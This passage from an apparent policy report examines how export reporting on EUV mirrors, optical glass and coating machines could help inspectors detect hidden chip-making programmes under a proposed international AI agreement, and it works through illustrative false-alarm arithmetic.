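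Five days later it was still uncertain whether the MATCH Act would be among them. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego considered the act too broad and said it might be delayed until the following year. The Dutch trade minister was on his way to Washington to try to stop it. His government argues that the Netherlands should decide for itself what Dutch companies export.

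### Why most alarms would be false

Even if governments closed all these gaps and recorded every order for glass, machines and instruments that a scanner programme might use, they would still have to find the few suspicious orders among the many innocent ones.

Take 2,000 orders a year, of which 5 are for a hidden programme. Officials screen them with a rule, such as flagging any new customer who wants unusually high accuracy. The rule catches 80 per cent of the illicit orders and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. (All these numbers are invented for illustration.)

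| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illicit orders | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Innocent orders | about 100 | about 1,895 | 1,995 |
| Total | about 104 | about 1,896 | 2,000 |

Only 4 of the 104 alarms are real, or one in 26. Most are false because innocent orders outnumber illicit ones by 399 to 1, even though the screen is 16 times as likely to flag an illicit order as an innocent one. For half of the alarms to be real, the screen would have to flag only about 0.2 per cent of innocent orders while still catching 80 per cent of illicit ones.

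Whether 104 alarms a year is too many depends on how much work each one takes to check. If each case took 50 days, the average for proposals under the Iran nuclear deal, about 14 would be open at any time. A small office could manage that if most cases needed only a phone call and a few documents. If every case needed a visit to China, officials might check only 20 a year. If they chose those 20 at random, they would have a 58 per cent chance of including at least one of the four real alarms, which they would still have to recognise as real during the visit.

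Finished EUV projection mirrors are much easier to track, because ASML is the only lawful buyer of them for production scanners. Officials can compare ASML's mirror orders with the number of scanners it makes and look closely at all other orders. Suppose resist laboratories, synchrotrons and makers of mask equipment place 20 orders a year for other large, curved EUV mirrors, and a hidden programme places one. Officials could visit the buyers behind all 21 orders without screening them first, although a careful programme would avoid placing such an order.

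### What a reporting scheme would need

Draft AI agreements such as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* include checks on chips and chip factories. A scheme for optics would extend these checks to the suppliers' suppliers. It could borrow from nuclear export reporting, which does not cover enquiries or refused orders.

The scheme should cover all orders, but enquiries only for the rarest items, such as finished EUV mirrors, sets of holograms for testing aspheres and custom coatings for 13.5 nm light. Enquiries matter because a seller that turns away an unknown buyer has no sale to report. But sellers receive far more enquiries than orders. If they reported ten enquiries for each of the 2,000 orders, and most came from innocent customers, the same screen would raise about 1,000 false alarms.

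Reports of glass sales would need to give the size of the blanks, how much their expansion varies and their zero-crossing temperatures. Reports on coatings would need the size of the mirror, the wavelength it should reflect best and the angles at which light will strike it. For a finished mirror, the figure error and shape matter most. But a seller can report only what it knows. Under the current US rules for large aspheres, a manufacturer doesn't have to measure roughness unless it designed or made the optic to meet the limit, so an optic could be smooth enough to need a licence without anyone recording that it is.

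Serial numbers would help track durable goods such as coating machines, finishing machines and measuring instruments. If makers reported each machine's number, its location and any later request for spare parts, inspectors could ask to see a machine that had moved. Inspectors could track the sealed mirror modules in ASML's scanners the same way. Glass is harder to mark because polishing removes the surface, but a maker could keep a sample of each melt for comparison.

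Inspectors would gain most from pooling the reports. Suppose a glassmaker is five times as likely to report a buyer who is running a hidden programme as one who is not. If the odds that a buyer is running one start at 1 to 399, one such report raises them to only about 1 to 80. Similar reports about the same buyer from a coating company and an instrument maker would raise the odds to about 1 to 3, and a fourth would make a hidden programme more likely than not. This calculation assumes that the reports are independent, which they would not be if the buyer were an observatory that needed all four products for a telescope. Inspectors also could not combine the reports if four front companies placed the orders and nobody connected them.

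Finally, inspectors would need the right to visit the address on the order at short notice, see the goods and ask the buyer for drawings. At present, the Chinese state can refuse such a visit. An agreement could make refusal itself a violation, so that a state would face some consequence for refusing.

### Secrecy, stockpiles and home-made parts

Companies would object to handing over these details. A list of zero-crossing temperatures and coating angles would help a rival to reconstruct Zeiss's optical design, and the inspectorate might employ citizens of states that want to copy it. The inspectorate could reduce the risk by recording ASML's orders from Zeiss only as a number of sealed modules and requiring full details only for other customers' orders. The most sensitive data it collected would then concern the orders that inspectors most need to understand. Those customers might object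 too, since a chip-equipment company may not want to reveal that it is developing a new inspection tool.

Stockpiles are harder to deal with. The American Enterprise Institute notes that the Netherlands did not extend its export controls to more DUV machines and measuring tools until September 2024, about two years after the United States tightened its own rules, and that Chinese companies used the time to buy them. Negotiating an international agreement would probably give buyers at least as much warning. Even the MATCH Act, with its 150-day deadline, acknowledges that an extension could allow more stockpiling.

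An agreement could require sellers to report their sales from the previous ten or fifteen years, and require buyers to show where the goods are now. Few companies make large coating and ion beam machines, so a reasonably complete list of those machines seems achievable. Glass sold years ago would be much harder to trace, because customers cut it up, polish it and sometimes break it.

The only records of glass, coatings and ion beam machines that China makes for itself would be inside China. An agreement could require Chinese suppliers to report under the same rules as German ones, and inspectors could compare their reported sales with the electricity, raw materials and staff they used. But a glassmaker that supplies a secret programme on its government's orders will not report the sale, and a company that makes many kinds of glass could easily hide a few extra tonnes in its output.
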